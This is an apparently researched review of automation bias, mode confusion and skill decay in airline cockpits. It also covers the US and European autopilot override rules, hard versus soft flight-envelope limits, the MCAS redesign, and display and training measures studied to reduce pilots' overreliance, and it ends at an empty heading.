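In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 undergraduates follow a moving target with a joystick while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced all but six of the events and recommended a response to each one it announced. Six of those recommendations were wrong. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

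| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of six | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid followed about two-thirds of its wrong recommendations, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. They also missed far more of the unannounced events than the students without the aid, which suggests that it had partly replaced their own checking.

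The aid still improved the overall score. With it, each student gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. If the students' error rates had stayed the same, the aid would have remained useful until it failed on about a fifth of the events.

On average, these students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Although they underestimated its reliability, they still acted as if they had no need to check it. Asking people how much they trust a system may therefore be a poor way to measure how much they rely on it.

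Pilots have more training than undergraduate test subjects, and more to lose. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpits through simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. In one case, pilots received a false engine-fire message that the other instruments did not support, and shut the engine down anyway. When they explained their decisions afterwards, pilots also tended to remember expected cues that had not been there. This also makes investigators' work harder, because a crew can sincerely report a cross-check that never happened.

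Following a false warning is not always a mistake. Wiener and Curry described a Texas International DC-9 whose stall warning went off at about 150 knots during its take-off run at Denver. The airspeed and pitch were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before. They abandoned the take-off and ran off the end of the runway, badly damaging the aircraft and injuring some passengers. Wiener and Curry thought the pilots probably had to treat the warning as genuine, because continuing with an aircraft that might not fly could have been much worse. The pilots had a split second to decide and, unlike Skitka's students, had no gauges they knew to be always right.

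### Losing track of the mode

In those experiments the automation made mistakes. Mode confusion can happen even when the automation makes none, so to study it an experimenter has to find out what the pilot thinks the automation is doing.

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) had airline pilots fly a simulated trip containing situations that had confused crews in earlier surveys and incident reports. They then tested what the pilots knew about the flight management system and whether they could keep track of its modes. The pilots could make the system do what they wanted in routine situations, but some had trouble in unusual ones, especially when time was short, because they did not know how a mode would behave or which one was active.

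This fits Bainbridge's point that people learn how a system works by using it and seeing the results. A pilot may select the same few modes on hundreds of flights without meeting the condition that makes one of them behave differently. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, Javaux (1998) tried to explain and predict such results from the complexity of the pilot's interaction with the Boeing 737's autopilot. If he is right, engineers could look for the confusing parts of a design before any crew flew it.

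The problem persisted on newer aircraft. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) observed mode errors and surprises during complete simulated flights on the Airbus A320. In their view, mode awareness includes knowing both what the automation is doing and what it will do next. They regard the errors and surprises as breakdowns in coordination between the crew and the automation, and do not blame pilots alone.

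Sarter and Woods chose situations likely to reveal gaps in knowledge, so their results show that experienced pilots have such gaps, but not how often the gaps matter. A simulated flight can include several of these situations in a few hours, while most real flights may include none.

### Which skills fade

Bainbridge expected people to lose both the physical skill of controlling a process and the knowledge needed to diagnose it. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested the skill and the knowledge separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen airline pilots, averaging 17,844 flight hours, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator at a NASA research centre while the experimenters switched off different parts of the automation.

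The pilots' hand-eye skills held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with the autopilot and flight director both off. Even so, on the arrival and the approach they did not make significantly more errors flying that way than they did with more automation. They had more trouble during the missed approach, or go-around. Without the flight director, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with two of 32 when they had the flight director and autothrottle. (The text of the paper swaps the two conditions, but the results table gives them this way round.)

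Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach using radio beacons, without the flight management computer. All but one tuned the radio correctly, so they still knew how to operate the equipment. But seven misjudged where to begin the missed approach, six did not fly the published heading after it, and three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach. Four failed to begin a descent they had read from the chart and said aloud. Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without an error. The pilots had mostly stopped keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

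The researchers then made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have alerted the pilots.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left the assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left the assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

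Nearly every pilot noticed each problem, but they often got into trouble anyway. Most followed the faulty altimeter even though the cockpit had a working one. In the airspeed failure, which resembles the one on Air France 447, 14 of the 16 pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning four to 13 times.

The test was harsher than a real flight in some ways, because the other pilot was working for the experimenters and did not point out problems, and the alerting system was off. But it was also easier, because the pilots had more warning than they would on a real flight. They had just filled in a questionnaire about manual flying and puzzling instruments, and anyone in a simulator expects something to go wrong.

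Casner and colleagues also interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that a companion study from the same sessions found that pilots' minds sometimes wandered during uneventful periods, even though automation is supposed to give them more time to think ahead.

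Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.83, so the true relationship could be very weak or very strong. The cause is also uncertain. Pilots who stop following the flight may lose their navigation skills, as the researchers suggest, or the less attentive pilots may never have been as good at navigating.

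Nobody had tested these pilots years earlier, and the experiment had no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so the researchers could only infer from the simulator results that the pilots' skills had declined. That inference is reasonable for navigation, because all 16 had trained extensively with radio beacons and none still practised with them.

The better result for hand flying may not apply to younger pilots. The pilots in the group had flown an average of nearly 5,000 hours each in aircraft without a flight management computer, about 27% of the group's flying. Casner and colleagues caution that their findings assume a pilot first learned the skill thoroughly. Bainbridge raised the same concern in 1983, writing that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

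Researchers need to compare people with and without automation to separate its effect from the effect of time. *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning* (Volz and Dorneich, 2020) made this comparison by dividing participants into three groups and testing whether their flight-planning skills declined when automation did the work. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) cites that experiment as early evidence that automation may weaken the skills needed for manual planning calculations.

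Lubold and colleagues, working for the FAA, studied the effects of time away from flying. Eight of their 24 pilots were current, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight 12 to 24 months earlier. Each flew seven scenarios based on a trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles, in either a 737 or an A320 simulator.

The pilots' knowledge of how the flight management system, autopilot, autothrottle and mode displays work together seemed to fade most. They were more likely to retain the basic principles of the flight controls and engines, and they still remembered the terrain around Phoenix. Their ability to collect and combine information and make estimates also seemed to suffer more than their ability to plan or communicate. If this is right, pilots returning to work may be better prepared to fly the aircraft than to supervise its automation.

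But with only four pilots per group on each aircraft type, one or two individuals could account for a difference. Some weaknesses were also unrelated to absence from flying. Half of the 24 pilots had trouble entering and checking a holding pattern, in which an aircraft circles while it waits, and current pilots were no better at it than the others. Lubold and colleagues suggest that changes in technology and procedures may contribute, along with the habit of always doing a task the same way.

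They also found that pilots were sometimes wrong about what they had done in the simulator, which is another reason to be cautious about surveys that ask pilots about their own skills.

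## Rules and designs that let pilots override an autopilot

Until 2006, the US rule on airliner autopilots required a quick release button on each control wheel but included little about pilots who applied force to the controls while the autopilot was on. According to the FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), the proposal that led to the present rule, designers had assumed that pilots dissatisfied with the autopilot would always switch it off before moving the controls.

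Pilots did not always disconnect the autopilot before using the controls themselves. After the Nagoya crash, the FAA formed a team to study how crews work with automation, and the team reported in June 1996. A month later, an American Airlines MD-11 was descending to 24,000 ft near Westerly, Rhode Island, when the captain began to doubt that it would level off. The first officer tried to slow the descent with a thumbwheel on the autopilot panel but could not. The captain then pulled back on the control column and disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft immediately pitched up at 2.3 g and then oscillated, injuring four people. The autopilot had presumably been resisting the captain's pull, which took full effect once the autopilot was disconnected.

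### What the rule requires

The current rule, the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, covers the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director together. Much of it concerns "transients", which are disturbances not explained by the crew's inputs or the weather. The crew can easily handle a minor transient, though it may cause passengers some discomfort. A significant transient may cause non-fatal injuries, but the crew must be able to recover from it without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

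| Event | Conditions | Largest transient allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engaging the system or switching a mode or sensor | Any | Minor |
| Disengaging | Normal | Minor |
| Disengaging | Severe weather or a system failure | Significant |

According to the Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), Transport Canada objected to defining a transient by the injuries it causes. The FAA kept the definition because it wanted its categories of transient to match those engineers already used for system failures.

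Another dispute was over whether to class a pilot override as a normal event. A member of the industry working group objected, fearing that the FAA and manufacturers would come to accept pushing on the controls as a routine substitute for the disconnect button. The FAA answered that if it classed an override as abnormal, the rule would permit a significant transient whenever a pilot overrode the autopilot. It therefore treats an override as normal, but says that overriding is not the preferred way to disengage the autopilot.

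The autopilot must not create a "potential hazard" when a pilot overrides it. One such hazard is what the FAA calls a "jackknife", in which the stabiliser and elevator push in opposite directions. The aircraft may fly steadily like this until the pilot lets go or the autopilot disconnects. The crew at Nagoya put their A300 in much the same state.

The European rule matches the American one almost paragraph by paragraph. However, EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*, a page of certification rules that also covers flight guidance, prohibits an "unsafe condition" during an override, which is the phrase the working group originally proposed. The FAA changed it to "potential hazard" because "unsafe condition" has a specific legal meaning in US rules on mandatory repairs, and it considers the two versions equivalent. Read literally, the American wording applies sooner, because a jackknifed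 aircraft is a potential hazard before anything goes wrong.

Both rules also require manufacturers to assess what happens if the disconnect button fails. A manufacturer that claims pilots can land by hand with the autopilot still engaged should demonstrate it in flight.

After the autopilot disengages, pilots must get a warning, which in EASA's terms calls for an immediate response. Autothrottle disengagement requires only a caution, which calls for immediate awareness and a later response. The FAA reasons that losing the autothrottle does not normally require an immediate change of thrust. Neither alert covers an autothrottle that stops controlling speed without disengaging, as happened on Asiana 214.

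The FAA and its advisers considered requiring autothrottles to engage by themselves at low speed, which is roughly what the Asiana pilot expected. They decided against it because many aircraft have no autothrottle, and some autothrottles need a manual arming switch to keep them from activating on the ground. The rule does require protection against unsafe speeds, but the FAA may accept an alert in place of automatic control.

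A separate rule, 25.1302, requires equipment that crews use from their seats to behave predictably and unambiguously, and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The European guidance in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* applies the rule to controls, displays, system behaviour and error management. The United States adopted its own version of the rule in 2013. Applying this rule takes more judgement than checking a disconnect force in pounds, because engineers have no comparable measure of predictability.

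The flight guidance rule applies only to new designs and significant changes to old ones. Replacing an analogue autopilot with a digital one is not by itself a significant change. Many aircraft therefore fly with autopilots approved under the older rule. The FAA estimated in the Federal Register that the new rule would justify its cost if it prevented seven accidents in 34 years.

### What a certification test must show

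The FAA's advisory circular *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), which is still active, describes one accepted way to comply. In a failure test, the pilot has to recognise the failure, wait for a set reaction time and then recover. The FAA bases the reaction time on how closely a pilot is likely to be watching.

| Phase of flight | Wait between recognition and recovery |
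| --- | --- |
| Climb, cruise, descent or holding | 3 seconds |
| Manoeuvring or approach | 1 second |
| Last part of the landing, for example below 80 ft | None |

Tests of a sudden failure should normally allow at least a second for the pilot to recognise it. If a fault rolls the aircraft from level flight at 5 degrees per second, the test pilot would begin to recover after four seconds in cruise, at 20 degrees of bank, or after two seconds on approach, at 10 degrees. The pilot may overpower the autopilot or disengage it, and must be able to return to normal flight without dangerous manoeuvres or excessive force.

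Movement of the control wheel alone does not count as a recognition cue. This exclusion is sensible because on China Airlines 006 the turned wheel was almost the only sign that the autopilot was running out of control authority. The FAA also accepts that a slow roll in cruise may go unnoticed for a long time unless the aircraft has a bank alert. If the system warns the crew before a dangerous disconnection, the test can omit the recognition and reaction delays, because the pilot should already be holding the controls and expecting a jolt.

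Manufacturers should evaluate whether pilots can handle failures during approach. The evaluation should cover any failure expected more than once in 10 million flight hours, and any rarer failure that would be hazardous if the pilots didn't intervene. The results help determine the lowest height at which crews may use the autopilot.

Separate tests cover pilot override. In each axis where force is supposed to disconnect the autopilot, the pilot pushes or pulls the controls, applying the force faster each time, and then releases it. The pilot also applies too little force to disconnect the autopilot and checks that the automatic trim does not build up a dangerous opposing force. If no amount of force disconnects the autopilot, the pilot overrides it for an extended period, presses the disconnect button and observes how the aircraft responds. To test autothrottle override, the pilot moves the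 thrust levers with one hand while flying with the other.

The extended override would probably have exposed the trim problem at Nagoya. The reaction-time tests are less convincing because the wait begins only after the pilot has recognised the failure. They show whether a pilot can fix a known problem, but the Eastern and Turkish crews did not know about theirs.

Boeing made a similar assumption about MCAS. A US House committee reported in 2020 that the company had expected pilots to counter unwanted trim within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

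### Overriding or disengaging first

The Nagoya accident and the MD-11 upset are good evidence for pressing the disconnect button before moving the controls. The pilot then has no opposing autopilot command to overcome and no built-up force to release.

The FAA nevertheless refused to prohibit overrides. It reasoned that crews might need to overpower the autopilot to make a sudden avoidance manoeuvre or, in some failures, as a last resort for regaining control.

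If an autopilot disengages when a pilot applies force to the controls, the designer has to choose how much force it takes. On Eastern 401's L-1011, a pilot could cancel altitude hold by accident because it took so little force. On the A300 that crashed at Nagoya, no amount of force disconnected the autopilot in go-around mode. A threshold between these extremes still needs a clear alert, because a pilot can disconnect the autopilot by accident and leave nobody flying the aircraft.

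These accidents cannot show which design is safer in general, since investigators rarely hear about overrides that ended well. Airlines could use flight data to compare disconnections by force on the controls with disconnections by button in similar situations, and measure how far each aircraft strayed from its intended path. A simulator experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could randomly assign crews to an autopilot that disconnects under force or one that needs the button, introduce an unexpected fault, and time how long each crew takes to regain control.

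Until someone does this, the best course is to train pilots to press the disconnect button first while designing the autopilot to tolerate an override. Pressing the button first matters less when the unwanted command comes from the flight controls themselves, as on Qantas 72.

### Hard limits and soft limits

When drafting the rule, the FAA also considered requiring flight guidance systems to protect the whole flight envelope. It decided that this would cost too much for the benefit, since most of the relevant accidents involved speed, and that such protection belonged in the flight controls. Airbus and Boeing have designed this protection differently.

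On a fly-by-wire Airbus in normal law, the pilot cannot use the sidestick to exceed certain limits, including 67 degrees of bank, about 2.5 g with the flaps up, and an angle of attack just short of a stall. Boeing's 777 and 787 use soft limits, which a pilot can exceed by applying enough force. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the wheel pushes back towards level. Near a stall, the column becomes heavy and the pilot cannot trim the force away.

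The case for hard limits is strongest when an aircraft is low, slow and about to hit something. The most lift a wing can produce, as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, is roughly the square of its speed divided by its stall speed. At 1.3 times the stall speed, that is 1.3², or 1.69 g. One g supports the aircraft, so the remaining 0.69 g can curve its path upwards. In three seconds, this would raise the aircraft about 100 ft above its original path:

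½ × 0.69 × 32.2 ft/s² × (3 s)² ≈ 100 ft

A pilot who uses only 90% of the available lift for fear of stalling gets 1.52 g and gains about 75 ft. These figures ignore lost speed and the time needed to raise the nose, but they show how caution can reduce the height gained. With a hard limit, the pilot can pull the stick fully back and let the computers find the maximum lift.

To preserve this advantage, the FAA published special conditions in the Federal Register for one aircraft with a limit on angle of attack. The aircraft must reach the limit about as quickly as a conventional airliner would, and nothing in its behaviour may deter the pilot from holding the stick against the stop. The limit must also not impede recovery from wind shear.

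A hard limit can give the pilot less lift than the wing can provide. When an Airbus A320 ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, the captain could hold the stick fully back at low speed without stalling. But the NTSB found that a damping function in the control law kept the nose lower than he commanded in the last seconds before impact, even though the wing could have produced some more lift.

At low speed, a pilot gains little by overriding a soft limit on angle of attack, because the aircraft stalls soon after passing it. The limit on g matters only above about 1.58 times the stall speed, where the wing can generate more than 2.5 g, since lift rises with the square of speed. Certification rules require the structure to withstand 1.5 times its limit load before it fails, so a pilot diving towards the ground may reasonably exceed the g limit and risk bending the aircraft to avoid a crash.

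Supporters of soft limits cite China Airlines 006, whose captain pulled about 5 g in a recovery that everyone survived. Supporters of hard limits can reply that a limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive. The flight does not show which design is better, because each would have affected a different part of it.

Sensor failures are a better argument for soft limits. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at nearly the same reading during the climb from Bilbao. The computers used the two that agreed and rejected the correct one. They then lowered the nose to prevent a nonexistent stall, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 ft. The captain stopped the descent by holding the stick well back, but had no simple way to make the computers ignore the false readings.

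With a soft limit, the pilot could have overridden the false protection by pulling harder, but only after deciding that it was false, often while other stall warnings were sounding. Pilots also misjudge real stalls, as the co-pilots of Air France 447 did when they kept pulling back. Soft limits give pilots a better chance than hard limits when the data are wrong and the pilots realise it, but they protect less against pilot error when the data are right.

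### When protections drop out

Airbus aircraft remove protections when their computers no longer have reliable data or too many components fail. The main steps are as follows, although details vary by aircraft and failure.

| Control law | What the pilot has |
| --- | --- |
| Normal | All the hard limits |
| Alternate | The limit on g, but no hard limit on bank or angle of attack |
| Direct | No limits; the stick moves the surfaces in proportion, and the pilot trims by hand |

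The Boeing 777 similarly steps down from normal to secondary to direct mode, and it has envelope protection only in normal mode. It also has a switch that disconnects the primary flight computers and puts the aircraft in direct mode, so a pilot who distrusts the protections can turn them off.

Airbus pilots have a less obvious way to override the flight computers. After consulting their engineers, the Lufthansa crew switched off one of the units supplying air data, which forced the controls into alternate law and ended the false protection. In December 2014, EASA ordered operators to give all crews of these aircraft a similar procedure.

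Later that month, Indonesia AirAsia 8501, an A320, crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 162 people on board. A recurring rudder fault had been distracting the crew, and a pilot apparently pulled the circuit breakers of two computers to clear it. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to alternate law. The first officer then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, which the computers would have prevented in normal law.

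The two flights show why it is hard to decide how easily pilots should be able to remove protections. The Lufthansa crew needed to remove the protection and did so knowingly, but the AirAsia crew seem to have removed it without meaning to. A dedicated, clearly labelled switch would be a better way to remove protections deliberately than a circuit breaker, and pilots would be less likely to remove them by accident.

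### Why accident rates do not settle the question

Simple comparisons of accident rates cannot show whether hard or soft limits are safer. Airbus' statistics for generation 4 jets combine its own fly-by-wire aircraft with the 777 and 787, so the low rate covers both designs. Comparing the A320 with the 737 does not help, because the 737 has neither kind of fly-by-wire envelope protection. Comparing the A320 directly with the 777 and 787 is also unreliable, because the A320 makes many short flights while the other two mostly fly long routes, and flight length affects accident rates per flight and per hour.

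Fatal accidents are also too rare to show which design is safer. Suppose one design had 0.02 fatal accidents per million flights and the other had 0.04, with equal numbers of flights. Researchers would need about 70 accidents across both designs for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Generation 4 jets made 21 million flights in 2025. At that rate, 70 accidents would take more than a century to occur, even if every accident involved the limits.

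Incidents in which a protection activated would be more informative. Analysts could count how often each design prevented a dangerous manoeuvre, how often it acted on false data, and what the crew managed to do about it. Manufacturers and airlines hold most of the necessary records.

### The MCAS redesign

MCAS was part of the 737 MAX's flight controls, so the flight guidance rule did not govern it. Another US rule, 25.672, covers systems that augment stability. It requires that pilots be able to initially counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength, by switching the system off or moving the controls in the normal direction. The original MCAS could keep trimming against a pilot pulling back on the column.

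Boeing made three main changes before the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

The computers now compare readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. If the readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up, MCAS does not activate. On Ethiopian 302, the left sensor read about 75 degrees and the right about 15, so the new software would have kept MCAS off. Comparing two sensors does not show which one is wrong, but that isn't necessary because the pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

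MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. Each activation of the original version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, so two without a correction could move it by up to 5 degrees, enough to take it from a typical setting close to its nose-down stop.

MCAS can no longer move the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot counter it by pulling back on the column. This is the most important change for override because it does not depend on the sensors or the crew's diagnosis. If both sensors froze at the same wrong angle, as two did on the Lufthansa A321, comparing their readings would reveal no fault. MCAS might then push the nose down once, but the pilot could still counter it with the column.

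Even with the changes, a single failed sensor is difficult for the crew to handle, because the stick shaker on one side can vibrate continuously, falsely warning of a stall, and the airspeed readings may disagree. EASA allowed crews to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker, but the FAA did not include this in its procedure. In December 2022, Congress required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data to the MAX and a way for pilots to shut off false stall warnings.

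## Displays, procedures and training that reduce overreliance

A disconnect button helps only if the pilot notices a reason to press it. The crews of Eastern 401 and Turkish 1951 had working controls but noticed the problem too late to recover. Designers and airlines have tried to help pilots notice problems sooner by changing the displays, the division of work and the training.

### Words on the mode display

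In December 2007 the captain of a Boeing 737-700 reported that the aircraft had hit another jet's wake while turning to an assigned heading. The roll mode changed from heading select to control wheel steering. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

Rosenkrans (2008) writes in *Autoflight Audit*, a Flight Safety Foundation magazine article, that a typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes. When the mode changes, a green box briefly appears around the new text on the display, but Boeing researchers found that pilots missed 30 to 40% of these changes. In a 1995 simulator experiment, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change normally, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

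A person can look straight at an indication without understanding it, as Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*. A brighter box on a display might therefore attract more glances without improving understanding.

Designers can also simplify what the pilot has to understand. Boeing has presented a design with only seven modes for the whole flight, labelled by what the aircraft is doing, such as climbing or turning left. Engineers from NASA and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins used software that explores combinations of modes and pilot inputs to look for confusing logic. In a simplified model of a regional jet's system, they found hidden modes, ignored inputs and missing feedback about the current mode. This method can find such problems before anyone flies the aircraft, but only a test with pilots can show whether fixing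 them prevents confusion.

### Cues for touch and peripheral vision

Pilots have to look directly at text to read it, usually one item at a time. Sarter argues in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that cockpits rely too heavily on text displays and should draw pilots' attention to unexpected changes through other senses.

Sklar and Sarter tested a small device worn on the wrist that vibrates to signal changes in the automation. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), 21 flight instructors flew a simulator in three equal groups, which were alerted to changes by the visual display, by vibrations, or by both. The display-only group noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two noticed nearly all. Pilots with the device also responded to most changes about a second sooner, and in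 one case they took two seconds instead of five.

The vibration came on the inner or outer wrist, depending on which of two kinds of change had occurred. Pilots misread only seven of 168 vibrations, and their flying and detection of other traffic did not suffer. But they sometimes missed a vibration while using that arm, and on a real flight the aircraft's own vibration might hide the signal.

The participants averaged a little over 600 flight hours and used a desktop simulator. They knew that detecting mode changes was part of their task, so the experiment provides little evidence about crews that expect nothing to happen. An airline flight includes many routine mode changes, and pilots might learn to ignore a device that buzzed for all of them. The device would probably work better if it buzzed only for changes the crew did not command.

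Nikolic and Sarter instead used peripheral vision to alert pilots to mode changes, with either a more conspicuous version of the normal mode display or a strip along the bottom of the monitors. Both improved detection, but pilots who were busy managing the automation still missed many changes. In a follow-up experiment, detection fell when the cue appeared against a moving background of similar colour, which is typical of modern cockpit displays.

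Thrust levers that move with the autothrottle, as on Boeing aircraft, also give pilots a cue they can feel or see from the corner of an eye. The accidents suggest that this cue is useful only when the movement is unexpected. On Turkish 1951, the levers moved to idle when the crew expected idle thrust. On Asiana 214, they stayed at idle, so the pilot would have had to notice the lack of movement. Sarter writes that manufacturers removed some of the few touch and peripheral cues in older cockpits without thoroughly studying the effects.

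### Warnings before the autopilot reaches its limit

Under the FAA's "bark before bite" principle, an alert may sound when the autopilot has been holding a large correction for some time or is close to the limit of its control. According to the flight data from China Airlines 006, the autopilot had turned the control wheel 20 degrees by 10:13:05, when the aircraft was banked only 3 degrees. An alert set to sound at 20 degrees would have come at least 38 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 105 seconds before the captain disconnected it, although he would still have had to realise that the aircraft needed rudder.

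A lower threshold would give more time but more false alarms. Requiring the correction to last several seconds would filter out most gusts.

A US government and industry safety team has proposed a related alert for modes that conflict with the aircraft's energy (its combination of speed, height and thrust). Rosenkrans describes an Aeromexico DC-10 that stalled over Luxembourg in 1979. The captain may have pulled a speed knob while setting it, which would have switched the autopilot from holding airspeed to holding a rate of climb. The engines could not sustain that climb at high altitude, so the autopilot kept increasing the angle of attack.

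These cases show what the crew could have learned from an alert, but not how they would have responded. Wiener and Curry reported that terrain warnings greatly reduced collisions, which is indirect evidence that a well-chosen alert can prevent accidents. But terrain warnings call for one practised response, while an autopilot could be near its limit because of ice, a fuel imbalance or a failed engine.

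### Giving work back to the pilot

People who never do a task themselves tend to stop checking how the automation does it. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a short period of manual work would help. Much as in the 1992 experiment, participants did other tasks while an automated routine monitored the engines, this time in three 30-minute sessions.

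In the first 40 minutes of an experiment, three groups of participants detected few failures of an automated engine-monitoring routine. One group then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly switched to manual control, and a control group never did. After the routine took over again, both groups that had used manual control detected significantly more failures than before. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it did not test whether the benefit lasts for a long flight or for months.

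*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of automation that shifts tasks between people and machines, in aviation and other industries. This automation improved safety-related measures, such as detecting critical events, by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with such automation would do better than about 62% of people without it. At the lower end of the interval, the figure would be 52%, which is almost no difference.

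Few of the studies could measure accident rates. None measured long-term retention of skills, and the two that tested people's manual performance afterwards gave mixed results. Johnson also found that the benefits were smallest and least consistent when the system reassigned tasks because a person was performing badly. He warned that an unexpected switch can cause mode confusion.

An airliner system that automatically handed control back to the crew could recreate the problem it was meant to solve. A safer version would let the crew choose a quiet period, agree who does what, and then take over part of the work. Crews already do this when they fly part of the descent by hand.

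Airlines might also hold pilots accountable for checking the automation. In the 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable cross-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Punishing lapses would be risky because many pilots already worry about showing up in the flight data.

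### Decision aids that recommend an answer

Pilots can also rely too much on an aid that only gives advice. In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), 32 professional pilots chose where to divert in three simulated emergencies. A tablet listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and the fuel that would remain on arrival. The researchers compared four designs, with eight pilots using each.

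The last scenario tested overreliance. A power failure closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, and two of the designs recommended Hanover. The aid did not account for other diverted flights filling Hanover, and the pilots had been told that it considered only what the table showed. The researchers counted a choice as overreliant if a pilot picked Hanover without considering traffic.

| Design | What it gave the pilot | Overreliant choices |
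| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Airport data only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Up to three recommended airports once the emergency began | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous Support | Highlighted problems at airports throughout the flight, with no recommendation | 4 of 8 |
| Recommendations + Continuous Support | Highlights in normal flight, then recommendations in the emergency | 3 of 8 |

If the recommendations had no effect, a difference as large as that between one pilot and six would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The researchers estimate that recommendations made overreliance six times as likely, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39 times. The evidence that the other designs are safer than plain recommendations is weaker, because a difference as large as that between six pilots and three would arise by chance about 16% of the time if the designs were equally safe.

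The aid's highlights could mislead pilots even when it made no recommendation. It marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots knew the runways were usable but found the red hard to ignore, and some leaned towards Hanover.

Only two of the eight pilots who used plain recommendations considered the traffic, and both had worked out their own options first. Some participants suggested showing a recommendation only after the pilot has decided, much as a captain may hold back an opinion until the first officer has spoken. Zhang and colleagues note that such delays reduced overreliance in other experiments, but that users disliked them.

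Recommendations did not always save time either. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with the combined design decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone. Many had already used the highlights to plan for such an emergency, so they needed less time to check the advice. But the confidence interval runs from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster.

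### Procedures for monitoring

Many airlines have pilots call out each mode change so that both know about it. The FAA's 2022 circular on flightpath management, AC 120-123, reports that this works well until the crew gets busy, when callouts are among the first tasks they drop. Some airlines therefore ask for a callout only when a change is unexpected or comes at a critical time, such as during a go-around. Pilots then have fewer callouts to remember, but they still have to notice an unexpected change before they can call it out.

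The non-binding circular also recommends that airlines remove procedures that interfere with monitoring. One airline had required a passenger announcement as the aircraft passed 10,000 ft, just when pilots were likely to receive new altitudes and radio frequencies. It dropped the requirement so that both pilots could concentrate.

If the pilot flying misses something, the other pilot should point out the deviation, then suggest a correction, and finally take control if there is no response. Some airlines require the other pilot to take control after two unanswered challenges. A rule like this might have helped on Asiana 214, where the instructor acted only seven seconds before impact, but it too depends on a pilot noticing the deviation in time.

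Little research has measured how well two pilots monitor together. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of Boeing 737 crews partly because most earlier work had studied only the pilot flying. Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, describe a NASA simulator study that tested monitoring before and after training. Such a study can show whether training changes how pilots monitor in a simulator, but not whether the change persists months later on an uneventful night flight.

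### What the 2016 audit found

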